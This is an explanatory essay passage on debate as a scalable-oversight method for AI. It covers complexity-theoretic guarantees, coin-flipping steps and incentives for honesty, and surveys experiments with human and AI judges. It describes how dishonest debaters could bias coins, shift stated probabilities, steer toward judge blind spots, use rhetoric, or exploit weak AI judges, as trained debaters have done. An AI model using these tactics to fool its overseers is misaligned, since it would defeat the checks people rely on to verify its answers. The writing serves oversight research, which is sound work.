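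When the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, and the judge only compared the two claims, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The liar's remaining wins were mostly false claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because the rules allowed players to reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. An honest player could have proved that a 5 isn't an 8 by pointing to an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules didn't allow this move, and optimal play can't help when no refutation is available.

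### Debates against a random opponent

Complexity theorists have also studied debates in which one side plays at random. In 1985 Papadimitriou introduced *games against nature*, in which one player argues strategically that the answer is yes and the other only tosses coins. The strategic player must be able to win with probability at least 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes. Feigenbaum reports that these games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as debates between two strategic players.

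The threshold of 1/2 makes such a game hard to use. If nature tosses 100 coins, the strategic player's best chance of winning may be only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ lower when the claim is false than when it is true, and nobody could play often enough to notice the difference. Arthur-Merlin games, which Babai and Moran proposed, require a gap. The strategic player's best chance of winning must be at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. These games are also called *public-coin interactive proofs* because everyone can see the random player's tosses. Lund and colleagues and Shamir proved that even with the gap, they decide all of PSPACE.

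Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues went further in *Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, where the judge tosses a number of coins proportional to the logarithm of the question's length and reads only a constant number of bits from the debate. A true claim always wins against the random debater, and a false one wins at most a third of the time. If the judge requires a claim to win 20 separate debates, a false one is accepted less than once in three billion attempts. This format also decides exactly PSPACE, as did the version with two strategic debaters in the same group's earlier *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995).

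These theorems don't contradict the debate about prime numbers, where a random Bob almost never caught Alice, because they compare the best protocol for each kind of opponent. The protocol for a random opponent uses different moves and a different check. It has to spread a lie so widely that almost any challenge exposes it.

The standard way to do this is with polynomials. Suppose Alice claims that a polynomial P in ten variables sums to K over all 1,024 ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. She sends a one-variable polynomial g, which is supposed to give the sum over the other nine variables as a function of the first. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = K. If K is wrong and the check passes, g can't be the true polynomial.

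Bob now draws a number r at random from about a billion possible values, and Alice must defend g(r) as the value of the remaining sum with the first variable set to r. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree on at most three values, so her claim about the remaining sum is almost certainly false as well. After ten rounds, every variable has a value and the judge computes P once. The probability that the judge accepts a false total is at most 30 in a billion. Nearly all of Bob's billion choices are right, whereas in the debate about primes he might easily pick the wrong one of two halves.

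These are the forms of debate closest to coin flipping. One participant draws random bits, the other responds as cunningly as possible, and the chance that a false claim succeeds is exactly the R in the comparison above. But the method requires a claim that someone has already turned into algebra. An argument about where to go on holiday is in ordinary language, where a random objection is usually irrelevant.

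### Making honesty pay

Coin-flipping theory assumes that everyone outside the adversary's coalition follows the rules, even if they would gain by breaking them. In debate training, both debaters learn whatever wins. Honest behaviour appears only if it wins more often than lying does, so the designer has to prove that the incentives favour honesty, as well as prove what an honest player could achieve.

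Some cryptographers have also studied coin flipping this way. In *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, Chung, Guo and colleagues distinguish the usual requirement, that no coalition can cause noticeable bias, from game-theoretic ones, which depend on whether cheating benefits the cheater. The difference matters for two parties because the cheater in Cleve's attack gains by quitting.

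*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) treats a classic two-party protocol as a game with a penalty for quitting. One player sends an encrypted bit and later has to reveal it. A player who quits gets a payoff of 0, and the opponent gets 1. Following the protocol is then an equilibrium for players with limited computing power. Debates usually have the same rule, since a debater who stops answering loses, so Cleve's lower bound doesn't apply to those debates.

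A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of their game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Kovařík and Carey show what this would take, using a framework that separates the stage in which the debaters simultaneously choose their answers from the stage in which they argue.

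Suppose a question has one right answer, and a debater who gives it beats any opponent who gives a wrong one with probability at least w. If both give the right answer, each wins half the time. Because the game is symmetric and one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy must win at least half the time against every opponent, including one who always gives the right answer. If w is greater than 1/2, a debater who sometimes gives a wrong answer wins less than half the time against that opponent, so in equilibrium both debaters always give the right answer.

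So honesty can be the better strategy even if the honest side can't force the verdict. Winning 51% of the time against every lie is enough in principle, although a single debate would then prove very little, and training might miss so small an advantage. If the judge is partly random, the coin-flipping bounds are too weak to guarantee an incentive to be honest, because they allow a dishonest player to win slightly more than half the time and the incentive requires that player to win slightly less than half.

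The condition also has to hold for each question separately. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest player won 88.9% of the time on average, but on the remaining images a liar could usually win. Debaters who can see the image would learn to lie about those images.

### Against every opponent, or against each one

A *dominant* strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. If the side with the true answer can force the verdict, its forcing strategy is dominant, because no strategy can do better than always winning. So the honest debater doesn't have to predict the opponent, and it doesn't matter who chose a strategy first.

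Debaters with limited computing power may have no such strategy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol with a weaker guarantee. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then earns a reward if she can find a wrong estimate and tell whether it is too high or too low.

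If Alice's claim is true and she can support it in the right way, one honest strategy guarantees her a minimum reward against every Bob, however powerful. For each strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob, with somewhat more computing power than hers, who keeps her expected reward low unless her answers are mostly right. But different strategies may require different Bobs, just as each move in rock-paper-scissors is beaten by a different one.

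The forcing theorem removes this distinction when the debaters have unlimited power and the judge is deterministic. Either Alice has a strategy that beats every Bob, or Bob has one that beats every Alice. With limited power the order matters, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by playing Alice against herself many times, which requires Alice's strategy to be fixed first.

Their result therefore uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. They prove that when Alice is the leader, she answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. The proof assumes that Alice can answer all the subclaims, and that her conclusion isn't too sensitive to any of them. If ε is 0.01, the probability of a correct answer is more than 95%.

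The equilibrium has to be very precise, though. The error in the payoffs must be less than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels of subclaims and ρ measures how sensitive a conclusion is to small probabilities of error in its subclaims. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the limit is about 0.00004, for payoffs that range from −1 to 1. Training would have to bring both debaters that close to their best possible play before the theorem applied.

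Alice also keeps changing during training, so a Bob who could expose an earlier version of her may fail to expose the current one. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and gradually forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why this kind of training should reliably settle on optimal play.

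## Debate protocols that flip coins

Some debate protocols include coin tosses, and the theory of two-party coin flipping applies directly to that step. They need coins because human judgment varies. If three quarters of people would say that a study has a serious flaw, a procedure that relies on their answers won't always give the same result, and a debate about that result has to reproduce this randomness.

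*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, leave out those with clear flaws and run a statistical analysis on the rest. People have to judge whether a flaw is clear, so checking the whole plan would mean asking them about every study. In the debate, Alice carries out the plan, Bob watches for mistakes, and the judge examines at most one step.

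### One step of the protocol

The formal version of the plan is a procedure of T steps, each of which writes one bit. Some bits follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Others are the judge's yes-or-no answers, and the judge says yes to a given question with some fixed probability. Alice claims that the last bit will be a 1 with probability at least 2/3. If her claim is false, that probability is below 1/3. Each step then runs as follows:

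1. Alice states a probability p that the next bit is a 1.
2. A separate copy of Alice and a separate copy of Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, which they are supposed to draw at random.
3. The two numbers are added modulo 1, which means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The bit is 1 if the result is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob lets the debate continue or objects, which ends it.

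Suppose Alice says that people would call a study flawed with probability 0.75, and the copies supply 0.62 and 0.81. Their sum is 1.43, which has a fractional part of 0.43. That is below 0.75, so the bit is 1 and the study counts as flawed.

If Bob objects, the judge answers the disputed question many times and compares the share of yes answers with p. Bob wins if the two are too far apart, and otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never objects, the last bit decides the debate.

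### Why one honest number is enough

Let u be the honest copy's number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let w be the other number, which the dishonest copy may choose in any way that doesn't depend on u. If the two ends of the interval from 0 to 1 are joined to form a circle, adding w rotates the circle, which moves every arc without changing its length. The sum therefore lands in any given arc with probability equal to the arc's length, whatever w is. The bit is 1 when the sum lands in the arc from 0 to p, which happens with probability exactly p.

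For example, if p is 0.75 and w is 0.81, the bit is 1 when u lies between 0.19 and 0.94, an interval of length 0.75. One dishonest party out of two can't bias this coin at all, whereas in the full-information model one of the two could always force a result.

The difference is that neither copy sees the other's number. If Alice's copy learned that u was 0.62 before answering, it could send 0.38 to get a sum of 0 and a bit of 1, or 0.28 to get a sum of 0.9 and a bit of 0. Alice could then choose every bit whose probability is not 0 or 1, and so get any result the procedure can produce. Objecting wouldn't help Bob, because the judge tests only p, which may be correct, and nobody could prove that 0.38 wasn't chosen at random.

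Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of the same language model, or querying one model with earlier debate messages removed from its context. The guarantee therefore depends on the software that keeps the copies separate.

The honest copy's number also has to be close to uniform. Suppose the honest copy sends each of the hundred values 0.00, 0.01, ..., 0.99 with equal probability. If p is 0.75 and the dishonest copy sends 0, the bit is 1 for 76 of the hundred values instead of 75. In general, if the honest number falls in every arc with a probability within δ of the arc's length, the dishonest copy can bias the bit by at most δ.

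Bob decides whether to object after he has seen the bit, which resembles the quitting that Cleve's lower bound on the bias of two-party coin flips relies on. But an objection sends p to the judge instead of canceling the bit, and if Alice's p is accurate, she wins more than 98% of the time. So by objecting to an accurate p, Bob gains at most a 2% chance of winning a debate he was about to lose.

### Coins from a trusted source

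Coin flipping assumes there is no trusted party, because a trusted party could simply toss the coin. In a debate, whoever runs the debate on the judge's behalf can toss it. The judge's running time in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem grows only with the logarithm of T, which is too short to toss T coins. This may be why their debaters supply the numbers. The extra work of tossing T coins would be trivial for an ordinary computer.

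Two later versions use coins that the debaters don't flip themselves. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) gives the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A built-in function draws each bit with the probability that Alice stated, and Bob has to accept that probability before he sees the bit. The checked proof therefore shows that the protocol works if the coins are fair, but the argument that two debaters can produce fair coins is only in the paper.

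Prover-estimator debate, which is designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, also relies on what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call trusted randomness. Alice first answers the question, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. A coin then comes up yes with that probability, and Alice gets a reward if it matches her answer. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, the reward is 1/256, which is also the minimum expected payoff that the theorem guarantees to an honest Alice. If Alice could control the coin, she could collect this reward for a false answer and keep it by never disputing Bob's later estimates, so the protocol would no longer favour honesty.

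### How small shifts add up

Even with perfect coins, Alice can cheat by slightly misstating the probability p. Bob and the judge can only estimate p from samples, so they have to tolerate small errors. That tolerance could allow hidden messages, and it also lets Alice shift every bit a little in her favour.

Suppose the procedure takes a majority vote over 10,000 answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. If Alice raises the probability of a yes by 0.001 each time, the expected number of yes answers goes from 5,000 to 5,010. The standard deviation is 50, so this increase is a fifth of a standard deviation, which raises the probability of a yes majority from 50% to about 58%. A shift of 0.01 per vote would raise it to about 98%.

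Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect by assuming that the procedure is *K-Lipschitz*. Let O(z) be the probability that the judge says yes to question z, and P(O) the probability that the procedure ends in a 1. The condition is that for every other judge O′,

|P(O) − P(O′)| < K · max over z of |O(z) − O′(z)|.

So if no answer's probability changes by more than 0.001, the result's probability changes by less than 0.001 times K. The paper requires this for every input to the procedure, but *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the Lean code, requires it only for the input under debate.

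For the evenly split vote, K is about 80, and it grows in proportion to the square root of the number of votes. If 60% of answers are yes, K stays below 10 however many votes there are, because overturning the majority takes a shift of about 0.1 per vote. The XOR of many answers, which is 1 if the number of yes answers is odd, is even worse than the close vote. The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses it as an example of a statistic hardly worth asking for, since a single error flips it. If each of 1,000 answers has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, their XOR is wrong about 43% of the time.

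### The guarantee

For K-Lipschitz procedures, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a completeness of 3/5 and a soundness of 2/5. This means that Alice can win with probability at least 3/5 against any Bob if her claim is true, and Bob can limit any Alice's probability of winning to at most 2/5 if it is false. These bounds hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and the honest side needs only a polynomial amount.

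The exact values matter little. When someone asked whether the 3/5 in the Lean version was a mark out of five, Irving replied that it was a probability of success and only had to be above 1/2. Repeating the debate then reduces the chance of error. If a dishonest debater wins each debate with probability at most 2/5, the chance of winning most of 101 debates is at most about 2%.

This guarantee is also a bias bound in the coin-flipping sense. Under honest play, a false claim succeeds with probability up to 1/3, because the procedure is random. Dishonest play can raise this to at most 2/5, a bias of 1/15. A tenth of that bias covers Alice's small shifts, and the rest covers the chance that Bob or the judge draws a misleading sample. Saks's theorem rules out such a bound for two parties who can only exchange public messages. In this protocol, the copies cannot see each other's numbers, and a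 judge outside the pair can check a disputed probability.

### Shifts that depend on the history

The K-Lipschitz condition compares the judge with another judge who also answers yes to each question with a fixed probability. But if the same question comes up more than once, a dishonest Alice can overstate its probability at one point and understate it at another, depending on how the earlier bits came out. This gives her no extra advantage in a majority vote, where pushing every vote towards yes is always best, but other procedures are more vulnerable to it.

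Suppose a procedure asks the same evenly split question 10,001 times and outputs 1 if more than half of the 10,000 answers after the first differ from the one before. A constant shift of 0.001 has almost no effect, since it only lowers the probability of a change from 0.5 to 0.499998. But Alice can state 0.501 after a no and 0.499 after a yes. Every change then has probability 0.501, and the probability of a 1 rises from 50% to 58%, just as in the majority vote. Her gain of 8 percentage points exceeds the limit of 0.7 that the procedure's K of about 7 would suggest.

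Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof goes through the steps one at a time, replacing the judge's probability for each question with the one Alice stated. The replacement depends only on the question, so the proof covers every strategy Alice might use only if no question can occur in two different histories. This condition holds if every question includes all the earlier bits.

In a long enough procedure, this gap can break the guarantee. Suppose the same procedure has 100 million possible changes to count, and its cutoffs are set so that honest play accepts a true claim two thirds of the time and a false one a third of the time. K is then about 87. With the constants printed in the paper, Bob will almost never object to shifts of just under 0.00003. If Alice uses such shifts to make changes more likely, she gets about 2,900 more of them, where the standard deviation is 5,000. This raises the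 probability that the false claim succeeds from 33% to about 56%, well above the 40% in the theorem.

One remedy is to define K by the worst shifts that may depend on the history. K would then be about 80 instead of 7 for the procedure with 10,000 changes. The code in Irving's post supports this definition, since it gives each player the complete string of earlier bits.

A stronger condition also works. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) call a computation *robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers change. Their judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Suppose Alice can make each answer wrong with probability at most δ, whatever happened before. The expected share of wrong answers is then at most δ. By Markov's inequality, the share exceeds ε with probability at most δ/ε, so the output is wrong with at most that probability.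 A robust computation therefore behaves as if K were 1/ε, even against shifts that depend on the history. For example, if ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.01, the output is wrong with probability at most 10%.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when the answers come from people, who make mistakes anyway. They suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

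### What one dispute costs

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol for a judge whose answers never vary, Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. "Debate is efficient with your time", by the same group, proves that on the order of log n queries are enough for any problem that an efficient debate can decide, where n is the length of the question. A judge whose answers vary must be questioned far more often, because one answer gives little information about a probability.

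The 2023 paper sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge answer the disputed question 192·d²·ln 100 times. For K = 1, that is about 20 million answers per dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the Lean version uses different constants and advise readers who are unsure to trust those.

The printed formula calls for more answers than necessary, but the number is large mainly because of the precision required. With K = 1, the judge rejects any p that differs from the observed share by 1/600 or more. The proof requires that share to be within 1/1,200 of the true probability at least 98% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper bound than the paper's, guarantees this with about 3.3 million answers. For a question that divides people evenly, even a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives about 2 million.

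Each dispute needs fewer answers if a dishonest debater is allowed to win more often. If the limit is 49% of the time instead of 40%, d can fall from 150 to 11, and about 18,000 answers are enough. But it would then take more than 10,000 debates, instead of 101, to reduce the chance of a wrong overall verdict to 2%.

The number of answers the protocol needs grows with K², while checking the whole procedure takes at most T answers. For large T, the protocol therefore saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. In the evenly split vote, K grows as fast as the square root of T. With the printed constants, a single dispute over that vote would take well over 100 billion answers, although the vote has only 10,000. At K = 1, the protocol starts to save work at about 20 million questions, far more than a review of the caffeine literature would need.

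Robust computations take fewer questions to check, because the judge looks for wrong answers instead of estimating probabilities. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol needs on the order of 1/ε questions, compared with 1/ε² when K is 1/ε, and it uses one AI system instead of two. It assumes that a cheating system has only polynomial computing power. When a computation depends on every answer being right, a protocol with a single system can't reduce the number of questions this way, since the judge would have to check all of the answers.

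The debaters also need to predict the judge's answers very accurately. In the caffeine example, if Alice states 0.75 and K is 1, she survives an objection only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of the judge's answers are yes. An honest Alice who predicts 75% when the true figure is 76% will almost certainly lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much of AI systems, and leave open whether a less accurate debater could succeed.

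The coin-flipping step is therefore the more secure part of these protocols. A dishonest debater can't bias the coin if the copies are isolated and the honest number is uniform, or if a trusted source tosses it. The 1/15 limit on the verdict's bias also requires an honest debater who knows the judge this precisely, and a K that covers shifts that depend on the history. Even then, it only limits how far the verdict can depart from what the procedure would produce with the same judge. If 90% of people would give the wrong answer to a question, an honest Alice has to assign that answer a probability of 0.9.

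## A judge who makes mistakes

In coin flipping, the designers choose the outcome function, and everyone can compute it without error. On the conference call, three 1s out of five make the coin a 1. Nobody can write down such a rule for a human judge. Debaters can learn from experience roughly how people answer a kind of question, but they can't be sure how a judge will answer any particular one, and some of the judge's answers are false.

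This uncertainty doesn't clearly favour the honest side. A dishonest debater has to guess how the judge will rule, while the adversary in Kalai and colleagues' attack proof can look up every result in advance. But the honest debater has to guess too, and in the caffeine debate an error of one percentage point was almost always enough to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether judging a debate still takes little work when the judge is an opaque system, such as a large language model.

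### The judge as a black box

A theorem that treats the judge as a black box can use the judge's answers but no facts about how the judge reaches them, so it must hold for every possible set of answers.

This requirement excludes some of the strongest tools in the theory of proofs. The polynomial method, which lets a random Bob catch a liar, sets a yes-or-no variable to a number such as 417,203,951 and evaluates the claim there. A person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but not what the answer would be if a yes-or-no fact about the study were 417,203,951. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in a 2023 paper that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false once computations may consult a black box. Two competing debaters can avoid this problem by halving their dispute until they reach an ordinary question that a person can answer, so the argument works whatever the person says.

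The possible sets of answers include wrong ones. Suppose the judge in the debate about prime numbers decides each leaf by eye and makes only one mistake, taking 91, which is 7 times 13, for a prime. Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, which is one too many. She adds one to the true count for every range that contains 91 and gives true counts for the rest. At each step, the only false count Bob can point to is the one for the range that contains 91, so the dispute narrows to that number, and the judge agrees with Alice.

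If Alice had claimed the true total of 168 and given true counts, Bob could have disputed each range that contains 91, and the judge would have sided with him at the end. As the theorem guarantees, the debate returns the total that this judge would reach by going through all 1,000 numbers alone, but that total is wrong.

### Independent mistakes

The damage a judge's mistakes do depends on their source. Some mistakes are independent, meaning they happen by chance, such as through a lapse of attention, and a second opinion would probably be right. If eleven raters each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, because at least six of them have to err on the same question.

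Mistakes of this kind also weaken a bias bound only slightly. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability at most e on every possible record of the debate. At the end of the game, the dishonest player's chance of winning is within e of what it would be with a perfect judge. At each earlier position, the chance is the largest, the smallest or the average of the chances at the next positions, and none of these can change by more than the largest change among those chances. So the chance at the start also changes by at most e. If e is 2%, a ceiling of 40% on the dishonest player's chance becomes 42%.

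The same argument works for coin flipping and for debate, but e has to bound the judge's error rate on every record. An average error rate of 2% isn't enough, because a dishonest player could pick records on which the judge errs more often.

### Systematic mistakes

A systematic mistake recurs whenever someone asks the same question. If all eleven raters wrongly believe that 91 is prime, their majority vote will also be wrong, and asking them again won't correct it.

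Real raters make both independent and shared mistakes. Suppose each is wrong on 10% of questions, including 5% that fool everybody. A majority of eleven is then wrong about 5% of the time, and adding more raters can't lower that figure. On some questions, a larger group does worse. If 60% of people get a question wrong, a single rater is right 40% of the time, but a majority of 101 raters is right only about 2% of the time.

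According to UK AISI, human biases are "highly correlated across time and across different judges". UK AISI's companion agenda, *Cognitive Science*, lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the causes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people check the work of more capable AI systems.

In practice, a model trained to imitate human judges would decide most training debates, which adds another source of error. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out during training. They therefore ask for bounds on how far the human answers systematically depart from reality and how far the imitation systematically departs from the human answers. They say nobody yet knows how low these systematic errors would need to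 be.

### Steering towards a mistake

Suppose the judge is wrong about 10 of 1,000 leaves. A random leaf has a 1% chance of being one of them, and a random sample of 100 leaves misses all 10 about 35% of the time. A debater who is allowed to pick the leaf can reach a mistake every time, because ten successive choices between two halves are enough to reach any leaf.

Both debaters can steer in this way. Alice chooses where to place a false count, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. If the aggregator is AND, one misjudged leaf can decide the verdict, although a majority vote could still give the right verdict with a few misjudged leaves.

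To steer, a debater needs to know where the judge goes wrong, and training can teach this without anyone intending it, because it reinforces winning arguments, including those that win through the judge's mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in AI-generated research, where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

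A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a judge will be in a debate. A human expert who misjudged only ten leaves in 1,000 would be doing very well, but a debater who knew which ten could still win whenever the verdict depended on a single leaf.

### A verdict that rests on one check

The danger is greatest in debates that use the judge's time most efficiently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits of the question and debate record that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict.

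This number can be small in their main protocol, where Alice writes out the whole computation and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. If every step is a simple logical operation, the judge reads the location of the disputed step, Alice's result for it, and its two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, the location takes 20 bits and the result and inputs take 3 more. In general, a computation of m steps requires the judge to read about log₂ m + 3 bits. Judges in efficient debates do a polynomial number of steps themselves, so applying the same method to the judge's work reduces what the judge must read in any such debate to on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the question.

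No protocol can do much better. A judge who inspects ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, has fewer than 2^ℓ places it might ever look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to look at each one, so ℓ must be at least about log₂ n. Choosing at random where to look saves at most about three bits if the judge must be right two thirds of the time.

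All of these results assume a judge who never misreads a bit or misapplies a rule. If the judge can make mistakes, checking only one step helps, as long as the mistakes are independent. A judge who errs at random on one check in a thousand gives the wrong verdict at most 0.1% of the time, whereas someone who checked all million steps would make about 1,000 mistakes.

The comparison is much less favourable for systematic mistakes. Suppose the judge would accept a wrong result at just one of the million steps, and that this step affects the answer. Alice writes the wrong result there and computes every later step correctly from it. This is the only real error Bob can point to, and when he does, the judge sides with Alice. If Alice's claim is true, a dishonest Bob can win by pointing to a correct step that the judge would wrongly reject.

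A judge is unlikely to get a simple logical operation wrong. But in a debate about a legal contract or a research plan, some steps are questions of judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem how much is lost by including such questions.

### Mistakes that the debaters cause

Something a debater says may also lead a judge to the wrong answer on a question the judge would otherwise get right. Coin flipping has no equivalent, since a coalition's messages can't change how the outcome function counts the votes.

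*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another an innocent suspect. The researchers made one plain debate for each of four stories, then 64 versions that rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment. The rewritten side used jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or ordered its points so that early information would affect how the judge read the rest. Neither side was allowed to invent facts.

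Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty suspect, earning a small bonus if they were right. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The four devices had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm any of them separately.

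Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The figure therefore describes rhetoric selected for its effect, as training would also select it. But only one side used the rhetorical devices in each debate, and if both debaters learned them, the effects might partly cancel.

A shift of this size matters when the debater with the right answer has only a small advantage. Suppose that debater would persuade 55% of judges, but the opponent's rhetoric lowers this to 46.4%. The honest debater then no longer wins more than half the time, which was the condition for debaters to prefer honesty. Adding judges makes the damage worse, because a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 84% of the time without the rhetoric and about 23% of the time with it.

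People make similar mistakes when the debaters are human. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and sorted the judges' mistakes by cause. In 38% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate too early. Some verdicts had more than one cause.

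Designers can block particular tricks with rules. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters with an AI judge. In one set of instructions for mathematical questions, they told the judge to ignore persuasive language and reject any solution that relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, because Alice might cite theorems that don't exist.

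Such a rule helps only against tricks that someone has already noticed. Kovařík and Carey worry that a debater might discover a "bug" in the human judge, or even turn to bribery or coercion. The first has already happened with AI judges. In a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

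### How often judges are right

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of debate that used language models in place of human judges. The test compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it, and with a judge who answered alone.

Debate beat consultancy when the consultant was equally likely to be assigned the right or the wrong answer. Judges also did better with debate than unaided on questions about a text that only the debaters could read. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate helped little or not at all, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse with a debate than without one. More rounds didn't help either.

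Kenton and colleagues found the arguments in their transcripts cogent and well structured, but the judges still made mistakes. They suspect that the usual training prepares language models better for answering questions directly than for judging a debate. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and current ones reason far better.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people and more recent models as judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again after it.

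The study had 507 human participants, none of them experts, spread over five experiments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The AI judges made more than 75,000 decisions. The main results were:

| Judge and method | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
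| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, and consultancy didn't, but the judges were still wrong in 42% of cases after a debate. The debater with the true statement won more often than not, which is encouraging for honest incentives, but the incentive has to hold on each question. The researchers also assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the results describe average cases, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. A debater free to choose its claim could look for claims that judges get wrong.

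The AI judges probably had less to learn, because most of the facts were already in their training data. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Some of the AI judges were also instructed to hold a certain belief about the topic, so the researchers knew the source of the resulting systematic error. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it had been told to hold the true belief, and fell from 13% to 8% when it had been told to hold the false one. In both cases, the debate strengthened the belief the judge had started with. The instructions may have caused part of this, since the judge was told to stay in character but also to change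 its mind if the reasons were strong enough. However, with the same kind of instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it held the false belief.

### Several judges, weighted by confidence

UK AISI proposes studying whether training signals improve when several people rate the same output, when confident ratings get more weight, or when raters discuss the question first. Carro and colleagues' experiments give early evidence on all three.

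Groups of human judges who voted after the debate were right 62.5% of the time, and 65.3% when votes were weighted by each judge's confidence. These were the best results for people in the study. But individual judges in the same experiments were right about 61% of the time after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate. Voting added about one point and weighting about three more.

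When the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, panels of seven voted no more accurately than panels of three, within the margin of error. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps little. Discussion among copies could also lower accuracy, which fell from 49% to 44% when panels of three had to reach a consensus. In panels without that requirement, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 26% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, this pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

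Confident judgments are somewhat more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only human judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but this excluded nearly three quarters of the judgments. Weighting by confidence may work less well against debaters trained to win under that rule, since they would gain by making judges confidently wrong. In the same study, consultancy raised judges' confidence without making them more accurate.

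Pooling judges' verdicts helps when the judges make different mistakes, which is more likely on a mixed panel. It doesn't help on questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, and a debater who can steer the debate will look for those questions.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

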